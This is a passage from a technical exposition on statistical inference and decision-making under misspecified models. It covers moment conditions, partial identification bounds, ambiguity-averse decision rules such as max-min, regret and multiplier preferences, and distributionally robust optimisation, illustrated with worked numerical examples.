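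If $\sqrt{J}$ exceeds 1.96, a researcher can reject any hypothesis at the 5% level by choosing suitable weights. Andrews and colleagues collected or computed $J$ for ten specifications in six papers. The J test rejected only one of them at the 5% level, but $\sqrt{J}$ exceeded 1.96 in four. They recommend reporting $J$ even if nobody believes the model is exactly true. Kaido, in *Discussion*, suggests limiting researchers to simple kinds of weights when $J$ is large. Neither remedy addresses the choice of moments. The coin example has one moment and one parameter, so $J$ is zero for every answer.

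Andrews and Sanders discuss three replies. The first is to restrict the choice of estimator, for instance by requiring maximum likelihood. Everyone would then report $\theta = 0.5$ in the coin example and predict two heads in 25% of pairs, when the truth is 40%. The second is to commit to the moments before seeing the data, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. This is hard to do credibly with well-known datasets, because earlier work has already revealed their contents. The third is to state which errors in the model the researcher fears, and to choose the estimator that performs best if those errors occur. They regard the three as complementary. Stating the feared error seems the most useful for deployment under distribution shift, because committing in advance to a false condition prevents cheating but still gives a wrong answer.

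### Enlarging the model until someone can defend it

The common defence that a wrong model is approximately right means little by itself. Armstrong (2025) shows this in *Misspecification in Econometrics* with a simulated example, in which a treatment starts at a cut-off and has no effect, and the outcome follows a smooth curve. Fitting one straight line on each side of the cut-off produces an apparent effect of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.096.

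Armstrong's review describes how researchers in several branches of statistics commonly deal with a wrong model. They enlarge it until they can defend it as correct, while preserving the meaning of the quantity of interest. Ordinary statistical criteria, such as bias and variance, then apply to the larger model, so no special theory of wrong models is necessary. However, the result depends on how the researcher enlarges the model.

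If measurements are normally distributed around an unknown value with standard deviation 1, the sample mean is the best estimator by the usual criteria. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber enlarged this model by letting a small share of the measurements come from any distribution. If that share is 5%, a few absurd readings can move the mean by any amount, while the median of a large sample moves by at most 0.066. The median is less precise if the original model is correct, and Huber's estimators are a compromise between the mean and the median.

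For moment conditions, the enlargement replaces $E[g] = 0$ with $E[g] = c$, where $c$ is unknown but no larger than some bound. Take the schooling example with the single instrument $z$, where $\text{cov}(z,x) = 0.5$ and the true slope is 2. Suppose that growing up near a college may be slightly related to ability, so that $\text{cov}(z,u)$ can be anything between −0.05 and 0.05. The estimate converges to

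$$\frac{2 \cdot 0.5 + \text{cov}(z,u)}{0.5} = 2 + 2\,\text{cov}(z,u),$$

which means a bias of at most 0.1. For an estimate of 2 from 1,000 observations, the usual 95% interval is 1.88 to 2.12. Adding the worst-case bias at both ends widens it to 1.78 to 2.22. (A slightly shorter interval, 1.80 to 2.20, is also valid, because the bias cannot push the estimate up and down at once.) With unlimited data the interval shrinks to 1.9 to 2.1 and no further. If the instrument were weak, with $\text{cov}(z,x) = 0.05$, the same violation could cause a bias of 1.

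The enlarged model also changes the best weights. Armstrong and Michal Kolesár showed in 2021 how to choose them for approximate moment conditions, giving less weight to a condition that may fail by more. Suppose we add the second instrument $w$, which is half as strong as $z$, and that $w$ is certainly valid while $z$ may be off by 0.05. With 1,000 observations, the efficient weights under the original model are 80% on the estimate from $z$ and 20% on the one from $w$. The weight on $z$ that minimises the worst-case mean squared error is 53%. With 100,000 observations it falls below 2%, because the larger sample removes almost all the noise but none of the possible bias.

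The data give only a lower limit for the bound on $c$, so the upper limit has to come from outside the data. Suppose that even in an unlimited sample $z$ gives a slope of 2.06 and $w$ a slope of 1.84. At least one instrument must then be invalid, and no slope makes both violations smaller than about 0.037. But the data would look the same if the true slope were 1 and the violations were 0.53 and 0.21. Armstrong cites proofs that in problems of this kind, a confidence interval that is valid under large violations cannot automatically become short when the violations happen to be small.

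### Bounds instead of an estimate

Sometimes a researcher can drop a doubtful assumption and still learn something. The economist Charles Manski showed this around 1990 for missing data. Suppose an agency wants to know what share of trainees found a job after a training course. 80% of them answer a survey, and 60% of those who answer have a job. If the people who did not answer are employed at the same rate, the overall rate is 60%. But people without a job may be less willing to answer, or people with a job may be too busy.

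Without any assumption about the missing people, their employment rate can be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate therefore lies between

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0 = 48\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 68\%.$$

A quantity is *partially identified* when the data and the assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. The width of the interval equals the share of missing people. In a survey of 1,000 trainees, sampling error adds only about 2.5 percentage points at each end, and a larger survey would reduce only that error.

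Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds. If the employment rate among the missing people is between 40% and 80%, the overall rate is between 56% and 64%. Manski also used variables that affect who answers but not the outcome. Suppose the agency sends reminders to a random half of the trainees, 90% of that half answer, and 60% of those who answer have a job. The bounds for that half are 54% to 64%. The agency chose the halves at random, so both have the same true rate and the narrower bounds apply to everyone.

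### What a known average in the target population adds

A designer who has data from one population and wants to use a model on another usually doesn't even know how many people are missing, as we do in the survey. *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias* (Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues, 2023) studies this case when there are no individual records from the target population but some of its averages are known, for example from a census.

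They use the same density ratio as importance weighting, $r = p^*/p_0$, but treat it as unknown. It may depend on the outcome as well as on the inputs, so the method allows changes in $p(y|x)$ that covariate shift rules out. For each function $g_j$ whose average in the target population is known, the ratio must satisfy

$$E_{p_0}[r\,g_j] = E_{p^*}[g_j].$$

The method finds the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest over all non-negative ratios that meet these constraints. It requires that every kind of case in the target population also occurs in the observed data.

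In the training course example, suppose that men and women each make up half of all trainees and half of those who answered. Men with a job who answered are 26% of all trainees, and women with a job who answered are 22%, for the total of 48% above. Knowing that half of all trainees are women does not narrow the bounds by itself, because the missing women might all have jobs or none might. Now suppose that payroll records show that men with a job make up 30% of all trainees. Only the employment of the missing women, who are 10% of trainees, is still unknown. The overall employment rate is then between 52% and 62%, a range half as wide as the original.

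In this example the agency also knows that 80% of trainees answered, so $r$ cannot fall below 0.8. If it did not know the response rate, women with a job could make up anywhere from 0 to 50% of trainees, and the two known averages would give bounds of 30% to 80%. A few averages can therefore leave very wide bounds if nothing else limits the shift.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on American census data from which they had selectively removed people. The bounds contained the true value in every experiment, and adding relevant averages narrowed them. The researchers also compared these bounds with those obtained by limiting only the total distance between the two distributions. The known averages gave better bounds in every setting when both methods used the same information, and in most settings even when the other method used the true distance. This makes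 sense because a limit on distance permits changes in every direction, while a known average rules out particular changes that matter for the answer.

They also applied the method to more than five million medical claims from COVID-19 patients. People with poor access to health care may appear in such records only when they are severely ill, which makes their risk look too high. Using published totals of hospitalisations and estimates of infections for each racial group, they still found a higher risk of hospitalisation for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for white patients, and for Black patients the bounds were close to a single value. This result relies on the assumption that only race, income and hospitalisation affected selection into the data. For complicated quantities, the search may also stop before it finds the true extremes, which would make the reported bounds too narrow.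 Repeated searches from random starting points gave nearly identical results, which makes this problem less likely but does not rule it out.

### Varying an assumed distribution

Many models need a distribution for an unobserved variable. A model of consumer choice, for example, usually assumes a particular distribution for unobserved tastes, mainly because it makes the formulas simple. Other distributions may fit the observed choices equally well but give different predictions about a new policy.

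Christensen and Connault (2022), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, keep the rest of such a model, written as moment conditions, and let the distribution vary within a given distance of the assumed one. They then compute the smallest and largest predictions compatible with those conditions. This is a form of *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much a conclusion changes when an assumption changes.

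One of their examples is the share of a population that lies below its mean. If the distribution is normal, the share is 50%. They then allow other distributions within a given distance of the normal, measured by *relative entropy*. For two normal distributions with the same spread, relative entropy is half the squared difference between their means, measured in standard deviations. At a distance of 0.02, equivalent to moving the mean by 0.2 standard deviations, the share can be roughly 44% to 56%. At a distance of 2, equivalent to moving it by two standard deviations, the share can be roughly 4% to 96%. As the distance grows without limit, the bounds approach those that hold with no assumption about the distribution.

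The computation is manageable because a mathematical reformulation replaces the search over distributions with a search over numbers, at most one for each condition plus two. For a model with 90 states and fixed parameters, Christensen and Connault report times of 3 to 44 seconds for a version with 272 conditions, and about a quarter of a second or less for a version that exploits the model's structure. The search over the parameters is harder and may miss the true extremes. The method also requires observed inputs with finitely many values, so it does not apply directly to images or other continuous inputs.

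Chen, Hansen and Hansen (2024), in *Robust inference for moment condition models without rational expectations*, use similar mathematics to reinterpret a failed condition. The equation for asset prices in Hansen and Singleton's work describes what investors expect. GMM tests it with averages from the data, which assumes that investors' beliefs match the real frequencies. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption. They suppose that the condition holds under investors' beliefs, and write it as

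$$E[M f(x, \theta)] = 0,$$

where $M$ is the ratio of believed to actual probabilities. They then limit how far the beliefs may be from the data.

Suppose the annual return of stocks over bonds is normally distributed with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, while a model implies that investors expect no difference. Among beliefs that satisfy the model, those closest to the data have the same standard deviation and a mean of zero. Their relative entropy is $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$. No beliefs satisfy the model if the limit is smaller than this, but many do if it is larger, and the method then bounds what investors may expect about other things. A reader can judge whether a distortion of that size is believable, which is more informative than only learning that the model is rejected.

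Chen and colleagues prove that some popular measures of distance, including the one behind the empirical likelihood method, can give a minimum distance of zero even if the model is badly wrong. These measures penalise beliefs that make an event too unlikely but not beliefs that make it too likely. If returns have no limit, investors can believe in a disaster with a tiny probability and an enormous loss, which can lower the expected return to any value while keeping the measured distance almost zero. Relative entropy does not have this defect under the conditions they give.

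### Who chooses the bound, and on what grounds

All these methods require the model's user to choose a limit on how wrong the original assumptions can be. The J test and the minimum distance of Chen and colleagues can show that a limit is too small, but not that it is large enough. Justifying an upper limit requires knowledge of the problem.

The best case is a limit that follows from how the data were collected. In the survey, 20% of answers are missing, so no compatible distribution can differ from a completed dataset in more than those 20% of records. Meza (2026), in *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement*, uses such facts to construct an ambiguity set that is certain to contain every distribution compatible with the data. Suppose we centre the set on a *reference distribution* in which all the missing people have no job. The employment rate is then 48%, and up to 20% of records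 may need changing. If we allow any 20% of records to change, including those of people who answered, the bounds are 28% to 68%. If we instead fill in a job for half of the missing people, the reference rate is 58% and at most 10% of records need changing. The bounds are then 48% to 68%, exactly Manski's, so a better centre can tighten the bounds without any new assumption.

Known averages are almost as good if they are accurate and describe the right population. Other grounds are weaker. Armstrong describes how researchers compare an unobserved cause with observed ones, assuming that the unobserved cause does not matter much more than the others. They also run *placebo tests*, in which they apply a method to places or periods where nothing happened and check the size of the estimated effect. A designer could similarly look at how far a moment condition moved between past years or between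 hospitals. Treating that movement as an upper limit assumes that the next shift will be no worse than the earlier ones.

A limit on statistical distance is often the easiest kind to compute with but the hardest to justify. Armstrong points out that, for moment conditions, a small limit on statistical distance allows each condition to fail in proportion to its variability. But a noisy measurement isn't necessarily biased, and an instrument can be invalid for reasons unrelated to its variance. An expert may be able to say whether living near a college is related to ability, but would struggle to say whether a relative entropy of 0.1 is too large.

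Armstrong suggests reporting results for several limits. In the schooling example, ignoring sampling error, the conclusion that the slope exceeds 1.9 fails once $\text{cov}(z,u)$ can reach 0.05, but the conclusion that schooling raises wages holds until it can reach 1. Readers who disagree about the limit can then still agree that schooling raises wages. Kaido proposes tying the choice of limit to the decision that depends on it. If the agency will continue its training course whenever more than 45% of trainees find a job, bounds of 48% to 68% are enough to decide. If the threshold is 60%, it lies within the bounds, and the agency needs either better information or a rule for choosing without it.

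## Rules for choosing when several distributions are possible

The training agency's bounds of 48% to 68% include its threshold of 60%, so it cannot tell whether to continue its course. When several distributions are possible, a decision-maker can eliminate any action that does worse than some other action under all of them. This test eliminates neither continuing nor stopping, and reasonable rules for choosing between them lead to different decisions.

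### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player chooses between winning $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. Red wins with probability 1/3, and black with a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The player then chooses between winning on red or yellow and winning on black or yellow. Red or yellow wins with a probability anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and black or yellow with probability 2/3.

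Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) reported that people very often bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Betting on red suggests that red is more likely than black, but betting on black or yellow suggests the opposite, since yellow wins under both bets in that choice.

The two choices also violate the *sure-thing principle*, which holds that a result shared by two actions should not affect the choice between them. The statistician Leonard Savage had used this principle as one of the axioms from which he derived the rule of maximising expected utility in 1954. Ellsberg questioned people informally, but some thoughtful people, including Savage, kept their choices after reconsidering them against the axioms. Ellsberg concluded that people care about the quality of their information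 as well as about likelihoods, and called poor or conflicting information *ambiguity*.

### Average loss, worst case and regret

A network of hospitals wants to use a diagnostic model at a new site. It can rely on the model alone (action A) or have a doctor check every case (action B). In state 1, the relation between symptoms and disease is the same as in the training data, and in state 2 it has changed. The loss from A is 2 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, while the loss from B is 6 in state 1 and 7 in state 2.

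Let $p$ be the probability of state 2. The expected loss is $2 + 8p$ for A and $6 + p$ for B, so A is better if $p$ is below 4/7. A Bayesian expresses all uncertainty about the state in one *prior* distribution and minimises the expected loss under it. With $p = 0.1$, the expected losses are 2.8 and 6.1, so the Bayesian chooses A.

The *max-min rule* instead judges each action by the worst distribution in an ambiguity set $P$. In terms of losses $\ell(a)$, it chooses the action $a$ that attains

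$$\min_a\, \max_{p \in P}\, E_p[\ell(a)].$$

The name comes from economics, where the rule maximises the smallest expected utility. If $P$ contains every $p$ from 0 to 1, the worst-case risk is 10 for A and 7 for B, so the rule chooses B. Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same rule, so *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2026) treats such methods in machine learning as data-driven counterparts of economists' models of ambiguity aversion.

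The max-min rule reproduces the usual choices from Ellsberg's urn. It favours a bet on red over a bet on black, because the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. It favours a bet on "black or yellow" over a bet on "red or yellow", because the lowest chances are 2/3 and 1/3. A rule based only on the worst *outcome* would not reproduce these choices, because all four bets can pay nothing.

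Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in a journal in 1989) derives the rule from axioms. Several are uncontroversial, such as the axioms that a person can rank all actions and that an action with better results in every state is better. The important changes from the standard theory concern mixtures. The standard theory requires that mixing two actions with the same third action in the same proportions never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action has the same result in every state. They add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, which says that a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either.

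In the urn example, bets on black and on yellow are equally attractive, and each may have no chance of winning. But if a player tosses a fair coin to decide between them, the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The coin toss is a hedge, but under the standard axiom a player cannot prefer this hedge to either bet. Mixing a bet with a constant result provides no hedge, so the weaker axiom is easier to accept. A person who obeys all the axioms ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions.

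*Minimax regret*, which Savage discussed in the same book, compares each action with the best one available. The regret of an action under a distribution is its expected loss minus the smallest expected loss that any action could achieve. The rule minimises the largest regret:

$$\min_a\, \max_{p \in P}\, \left( E_p[\ell(a)] - \min_b E_p[\ell(b)] \right).$$

B loses 4 more than A in state 1, and A loses 3 more than B in state 2, so the largest regret is 3 for A and 4 for B. The rule therefore chooses A, although A has the worse worst case. If the hospitals can split their cases, having a doctor check three sevenths of them limits regret to 1.7 in either state, while the max-min rule still requires a doctor to check every case.

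Charles Manski later recommended minimax regret for choosing between treatments whose effects are only partially identified. At its threshold of 60%, the agency would end the training course under either max-min or minimax regret. At a threshold of 55%, it would still end the course under max-min, because the true rate may be only 48%. Under minimax regret it would continue the course, because the largest possible regret is 7 percentage points from continuing and 13 from ending it.

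A weakness of regret is that the ranking of two actions can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the hospitals could also use an action C that loses 9 in state 1 and 3 in state 2. The best achievable loss in state 2 falls from 7 to 3, so the largest regret rises to 7 for A and stays at 4 for B, while C's is 7. The rule now chooses B instead of A, even though C itself is not chosen. Ellsberg pointed out that regret satisfies the sure-thing principle but violates another of Savage's axioms, that a single ranking covers all actions. Regret also cannot explain the choices from the urn, because both bets in each pair have the same largest regret.

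### Penalising distributions instead of excluding them

A designer often has a best guess but does not fully trust it. The *multiplier rule*, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001, considers every distribution $p$ but subtracts a penalty that grows with its relative entropy $R$ from a reference distribution $q$. It assigns each action the value

$$\max_p\, \left\{ E_p[\ell(a)] - \lambda R(p \,\|\, q) \right\} = \lambda \log E_q\!\left[e^{\ell(a)/\lambda}\right]$$

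and chooses the action with the smallest value. The number $\lambda$ measures trust in $q$. When it is very large, only the reference distribution matters, and the rule minimises expected loss. When it is close to zero, the rule looks at the worst state that $q$ considers possible.

Let the reference probabilities be 0.9 and 0.1. At $\lambda = 1$, the value of A is $\log(0.9e^2 + 0.1e^{10}) = 7.7$ and that of B is $\log(0.9e^6 + 0.1e^7) = 6.2$, so the rule chooses B. At $\lambda = 5$, the values are 3.7 and 6.1, so the rule chooses A. The choice switches at about $\lambda = 1.75$.

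The distribution that attains the maximum gives each state a probability proportional to $q\,e^{\ell(a)/\lambda}$, so it depends on the action. For A, the probability of state 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.997 at $\lambda = 1$, but only to 0.35 at $\lambda = 5$. For B, whose losses differ little between the states, it rises to 0.23 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.12 at $\lambda = 5$. The rule therefore penalises actions that depend heavily on the reference distribution being right.

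*Variational preferences* allow any suitable penalty $c(p)$:

$$\min_a\, \max_p\, \left\{ E_p[\ell(a)] - c(p) \right\}.$$

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterised this family and showed that it includes both max-min and the multiplier rule. A penalty that is zero inside a set of distributions and infinite outside it gives max-min. The penalty $\lambda R(p\,\|\,q)$ gives the multiplier rule, and a penalty that is infinite for every distribution except $q$ gives ordinary expected loss.

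The axioms for the whole family are weaker than those for max-min. Adding the same amount to all losses never changes a variational choice, but multiplying them by the same factor can. In the example, halving all the losses while keeping $\lambda = 1$ gives multiplier values of 2.9 for A and 3.1 for B, so the choice switches from B to A, because the same doubt about the reference distribution matters less when the stakes are lower. Max-min would choose B at any scale.

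We can therefore interpret a value of $\lambda$ only if we know the units of the loss. We also need to know the measure of distance. Suppose we replace relative entropy with half the average squared deviation of $p/q$ from 1. If the losses do not vary too much relative to $\lambda$, the value of an action is then its mean loss plus the variance of its loss divided by $2\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ this gives 5.7 for A and 6.1 for B, so we choose A, whereas with relative entropy we chose B.

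Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proved that, with at least three events that matter, the multiplier rules are exactly the variational rules that satisfy the sure-thing principle. They satisfy it because ranking actions by $\lambda \log E_q[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ is the same as ranking them by $E_q[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$, an ordinary average under a single distribution. So when no probabilities are known objectively, a cautious user of the multiplier rule makes the same choices as a Bayesian who trusts $q$ but dislikes large losses more strongly.

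The two differ when some chances are known. Strzalecki suggests using this difference to measure $\lambda$. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If the urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, the bet is worth $50 to someone who values money linearly. If the mixture is unknown, equal reference probabilities and $\lambda = 100$ reduce the value to about $38. A designer could make similar comparisons for the losses of a deployed model, but this would measure the designer's attitude, not the size of the coming shift.

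### Doubt about which model is right, and doubt that any is

A designer may have several plausible models instead of one reference distribution. Hansen distinguishes three sources of uncertainty. Risk is the randomness within a model, ambiguity is doubt about which model is correct, and misspecification is the possibility that none is. The max-min rule over a list of models handles ambiguity but not misspecification.

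Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop that trust. They call the models on the list *structured*, because each has a scientific or other substantive motivation. All other distributions are *unstructured*. Nobody believes in them in particular, but they represent ways in which the list may be wrong. The rule gives an unstructured distribution a penalty that depends on its distance from the nearest structured model. With relative entropy and a list $Q$, the value of an action is

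$$\max_p\, \left\{ E_p[\ell(a)] - \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p\,\|\,q) \right\} = \max_{q \in Q}\, \lambda \log E_q\!\left[e^{\ell(a)/\lambda}\right].$$

The right-hand side is practical to compute because it requires averages only under the structured models. The rule reduces to the multiplier rule if $Q$ has one member, and to max-min over the list if $\lambda$ is infinite.

Suppose the hospitals have two epidemiological models, which put the probability of state 2 at 0.1 and 0.3. Under the second model, the expected losses are 4.4 for A and 6.3 for B. Both models favour A, so max-min over the two also chooses A. If the hospitals doubt both models, with $\lambda = 1$, the values become 8.8 for A and 6.4 for B, and the rule chooses B.

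Every model on the list recommends A, and the rule still rejects it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use exactly this to separate the two kinds of doubt. A person who is uncertain only about which model is right should accept a recommendation on which all of them agree. Within their framework, they prove that anyone who always does so must be using max-min over the list. A person who fears that all the models are wrong has a reason to disregard their agreement, because they may share an error. (With common penalties such as relative entropy, agreement still settles choices between bets with the same two prizes, so the disagreement arises only when the stakes differ.)

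More data from similar hospitals might rule out one of the two models, which would shorten the list. It would not by itself show that the remaining model is correct, so the penalty would still be needed.

Taking the largest value over the list comes from an axiom of *caution*, under which a person chooses a sure result unless every structured model, after allowing for misspecification, supports the uncertain action. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also give a Bayesian version without this axiom. It puts a prior on the structured models and, in the simplest case, can average their values. With equal weights and $\lambda = 1$, the averages are 8.2 for A and 6.3 for B. Because every model on the list may be wrong, the prior gives each model's probability of being the closest on the list to the truth, rather than of being correct.

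This protection does not cover events to which every structured model assigns zero probability, because the theory gives an infinite penalty to any distribution that makes them possible. If no model on the list allows for a third state, for example, that state does not affect the choice at any value of $\lambda$.

### Bayesian objections and the replies

A Bayesian may object that worst-case rules count bad possibilities twice, because the prior already gives them their proper weight. Ellsberg imagined a decision-maker replying that they accept the best guess for small bets but want more protection when the stakes are high and the guess rests on little evidence. His own rule gives weight $\rho$ to the expected result under the best guess and $1 - \rho$ to the worst expected result. In the two-action example, with a best guess of $p = 0.1$ and every $p$ possible, this rule chooses A if $\rho$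 is above 0.48. The rule seems more reasonable than pure max-min when there is some evidence for the best guess, but it also requires someone to choose $\rho$.

A more serious objection is that the decision depends on how the set is drawn. In the example, max-min chooses A if the largest $p$ in the set is 0.56 and B if it is 0.58. A distribution just inside the boundary can therefore determine the decision, even though it would have no influence if it were just outside. The axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler do not settle where the boundary should be, because they imply that a person acts as if using some set but do not link that set to any evidence. Using a very large set does not solve the problem, because it may leave little of value to say about the decision, as Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*.

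Ellsberg noticed a related bias towards familiar actions. People tend to assign a narrow range of outcomes to what they already do and a wide one to anything new, so a worst-case rule favours the status quo even if it is risky. The range may seem narrow only because people ignore unpleasant possibilities. For the hospitals, a fair comparison would examine the doctors' error rate at the new site as closely as the model's.

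Penalties replace the sharp boundary with a gradual one, but $\lambda$ must still be chosen. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, propose limiting it with *detection error probabilities*, the chance of confusing the reference distribution with the feared one given the available data. Suppose that the state at each similar hospital is an independent draw from one of the two distributions. At $\lambda = 1$, the feared distribution for A gives state 2 a probability of 0.997. Data from one earlier hospital would distinguish it from the reference about 95% of the time, so this fear looks exaggerated if there are any such data. At $\lambda = 5$, the feared probability is 0.35, and even with data from ten hospitals the chance of an error would be about 16%.

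This is a sensible restriction when the doubt is about the process that produced past data. It is less convincing for distribution shift, because the sample contains no evidence of a change that happens after the last observation.

Another objection is that max-min can be inconsistent over time. Suppose the player in Ellsberg's urn example will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". In advance, max-min favours planning to bet on black or yellow, which has a known chance of 2/3. Both bets win if the ball is yellow. If it is not, the player updates every distribution in the set, which puts the chance of red between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Max-min therefore switches to red, against the plan.

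A player who foresees the switch expects to end up with the bet on red or yellow, whose lowest chance of winning is 1/3. Avoiding the information would keep the chance at 2/3, so a player who values money linearly would pay up to $33 *not* to learn whether the ball is yellow. This cannot happen to a Bayesian with a single prior, because learning that the ball is not yellow does not change whether red is more likely than black.

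Committing to a complete plan at the start avoids the reversal. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume such commitment in their investor example, deliberately setting aside the question of consistency. Commitment is easier for software than for people, since a designer can fix before deployment how a system will respond to each possible observation. But a designer who later reviews the system using the updated set may still want to override it.

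The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a suitable choice of the set also removes the conflict. The set must include every combination of a possible probability for the news with a possible set of probabilities after the news. For the urn, this means combining "no yellow balls" with "if the ball is not yellow, it is certainly red". The player would then prefer red or yellow from the start and never switch. However, the enlarged set contains an urn with 90 red balls, although the player knows that there are only 30. The player therefore becomes consistent by discarding a known fact and being more cautious.

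The multiplier rule with one reference distribution $q$ avoids the problem if all losses come at the end. It ranks actions by the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ under $q$, and updating $q$ by Bayes' rule keeps the rankings consistent. With several structured models, the rule takes the largest of several such averages, and reversals can occur again. Doubt about which model is right causes the inconsistency in this setting, and doubt that any of them is right does not add to it.

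## The worst case over all distributions with known moments

The max-min rule needs an ambiguity set, which can be the set of all distributions that satisfy the moment conditions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this a *moment ambiguity set*. The designer chooses functions $f(z)$ of the uncertain quantity $z$ and specifies their averages or a region that contains them. For example, fixing the averages of $z$ and $z^2$ gives the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance.

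Infinitely many distributions have the known moments, but finding the worst one often takes only a little algebra, as the oldest example shows.

### Scarf's stock-ordering problem

A merchant orders stock before knowing the demand $D$. Each unit costs \$2 and sells for \$10, and unsold units are worthless. The merchant knows only that demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Herbert Scarf solved this kind of problem in the 1950s in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, which many regard as the first work on distributionally robust optimisation.

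If the merchant orders $q$ units, the expected profit is

$$10 \cdot 100 - 2q - 10\,E[\max(D - q, 0)].$$

Only the last term, the revenue lost on unmet demand, depends on the shape of the distribution. Take $q = 122.5$. For every possible $D$,

$$\frac{(D-85)^2}{150} \;\ge\; \max(D - 122.5,\, 0).$$

The parabola on the left touches the unmet demand on the right at $D = 85$, where both are zero, and at $D = 160$, where both are 37.5. Its average depends only on the mean and variance of demand, and equals $(30^2 + 15^2)/150 = 7.5$. Expected unmet demand is therefore at most 7.5 units under every distribution in the set. Expected profit is then at least $1000 - 245 - 75 = 680$ dollars.

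No better guarantee is possible for this order. If demand is 85 with probability 80% and 160 with probability 20%, its mean is 100, its standard deviation is 30, and expected unmet demand is exactly $0.2 \times 37.5 = 7.5$. Repeating the calculation for other orders gives a worst-case unmet demand of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{(q-100)^2 + 30^2} - (q - 100)\right),$$

and the worst-case profit turns out to be largest at $q = 122.5$.

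If demand were normally distributed, the best order would be about 125, with an expected profit of about \$716. Ordering 122.5 instead would lower that profit by 36 cents and raise the worst-case expected profit by only about 30 cents, to \$680. The merchant's gain is mostly the guarantee of expecting at least \$680. Even someone who knew the whole distribution could not expect more than \$800, which is \$8 on each of 100 units, so the robust order secures at least 85% of what full knowledge could earn.

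The merchant needs to know the variance as well as the mean. Knowing only the mean, the merchant could not rule out demand of zero on 999 days out of 1,000 and 100,000 on the other day. Making the busy day rarer and busier brings expected sales closer to zero for any fixed order, so the robust choice would be to order nothing.

### One multiplier for each moment

The parabola is an instance of a general method. Suppose that the averages $E[f(z)] = \mu$ are known and the loss is $\ell(z)$. Any function $\lambda_0 + \lambda \cdot f(z)$ that is at least as large as the loss at every $z$ gives an upper limit on the expected loss, because its own average is $\lambda_0 + \lambda \cdot \mu$ under every distribution in the set. The lowest such limit equals the worst-case risk:

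$$\max_{p:\,E_p[f] = \mu} E_p[\ell(z)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda_0,\,\lambda} \left\{ \lambda_0 + \lambda \cdot \mu \;:\; \lambda_0 + \lambda \cdot f(z) \ge \ell(z) \text{ for every } z \right\}.$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove this equality, called *duality*, under mild conditions. One is that the moments are not at the edge of what is possible, as a variance of zero would be. The equality replaces the search over all distributions in the set, on the left side, with a search over one number for each moment plus the constant $\lambda_0$, on the right. For the merchant, that is three numbers. If the averages are only known to lie in some region, the largest value of $\lambda \cdot \mu$ over that region replaces $\lambda \cdot \mu$.

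Duality also explains why the worst-case distribution is often concentrated on a few points. The gap between $\lambda_0 + \lambda \cdot f(z)$ and the loss is never negative, and its average under a worst-case distribution is zero, so all the probability must lie where the two functions are equal. With $m$ moments, $m + 1$ points are always enough. The merchant's worst case needs two points, 85 and 160.

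A distribution in which demand is always either 85 or 160 is implausible. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a set defined by moments always includes some distributions that a designer with plenty of data could rule out. How much this matters depends on the loss function.

### When caution is cheap and when it is expensive

Suppose the merchant wants to know how likely demand is to exceed its mean by three standard deviations, that is, to reach 190. A normal distribution gives a probability of 0.13%. For a distribution with known mean and variance, the largest possible probability of a value at least $k$ standard deviations above the mean is

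$$\frac{1}{1 + k^2},$$

which is 10% for $k = 3$. Demand of 190 with probability 10% and 90 with probability 90% attains it.

If the merchant has promised to run out of stock at most 1% of the time, an order of 170 is enough when demand is known to be normal. A merchant who knows only the mean and variance needs to order 398 to be sure of keeping the promise. If demand is in fact normal, the larger order cuts expected profit from about \$659 to \$203.

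The mean and variance give a much tighter worst-case bound on expected unmet demand than on the probability of a rare event, because unmet demand rises gradually and a parabola above it can stay fairly close to it. The loss for a rare event jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and any parabola that stays above this loss is far above it in places. For squared error, the means and covariances of the inputs and the label completely determine the expected error of a linear predictor. The worst-case error therefore equals the ordinary expected error, and minimising either gives the same predictor.

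The robust order also depends on the unit cost. If each unit costs \$9.50 instead of \$2, a merchant who assumes normal demand would order 51 units, for an expected profit of \$19. But demand might be zero with probability 8.3% and 109 otherwise, with the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 30. Each unit of a small order then brings in \$9.17 on average, 33 cents less than it costs. The robust order is therefore zero.

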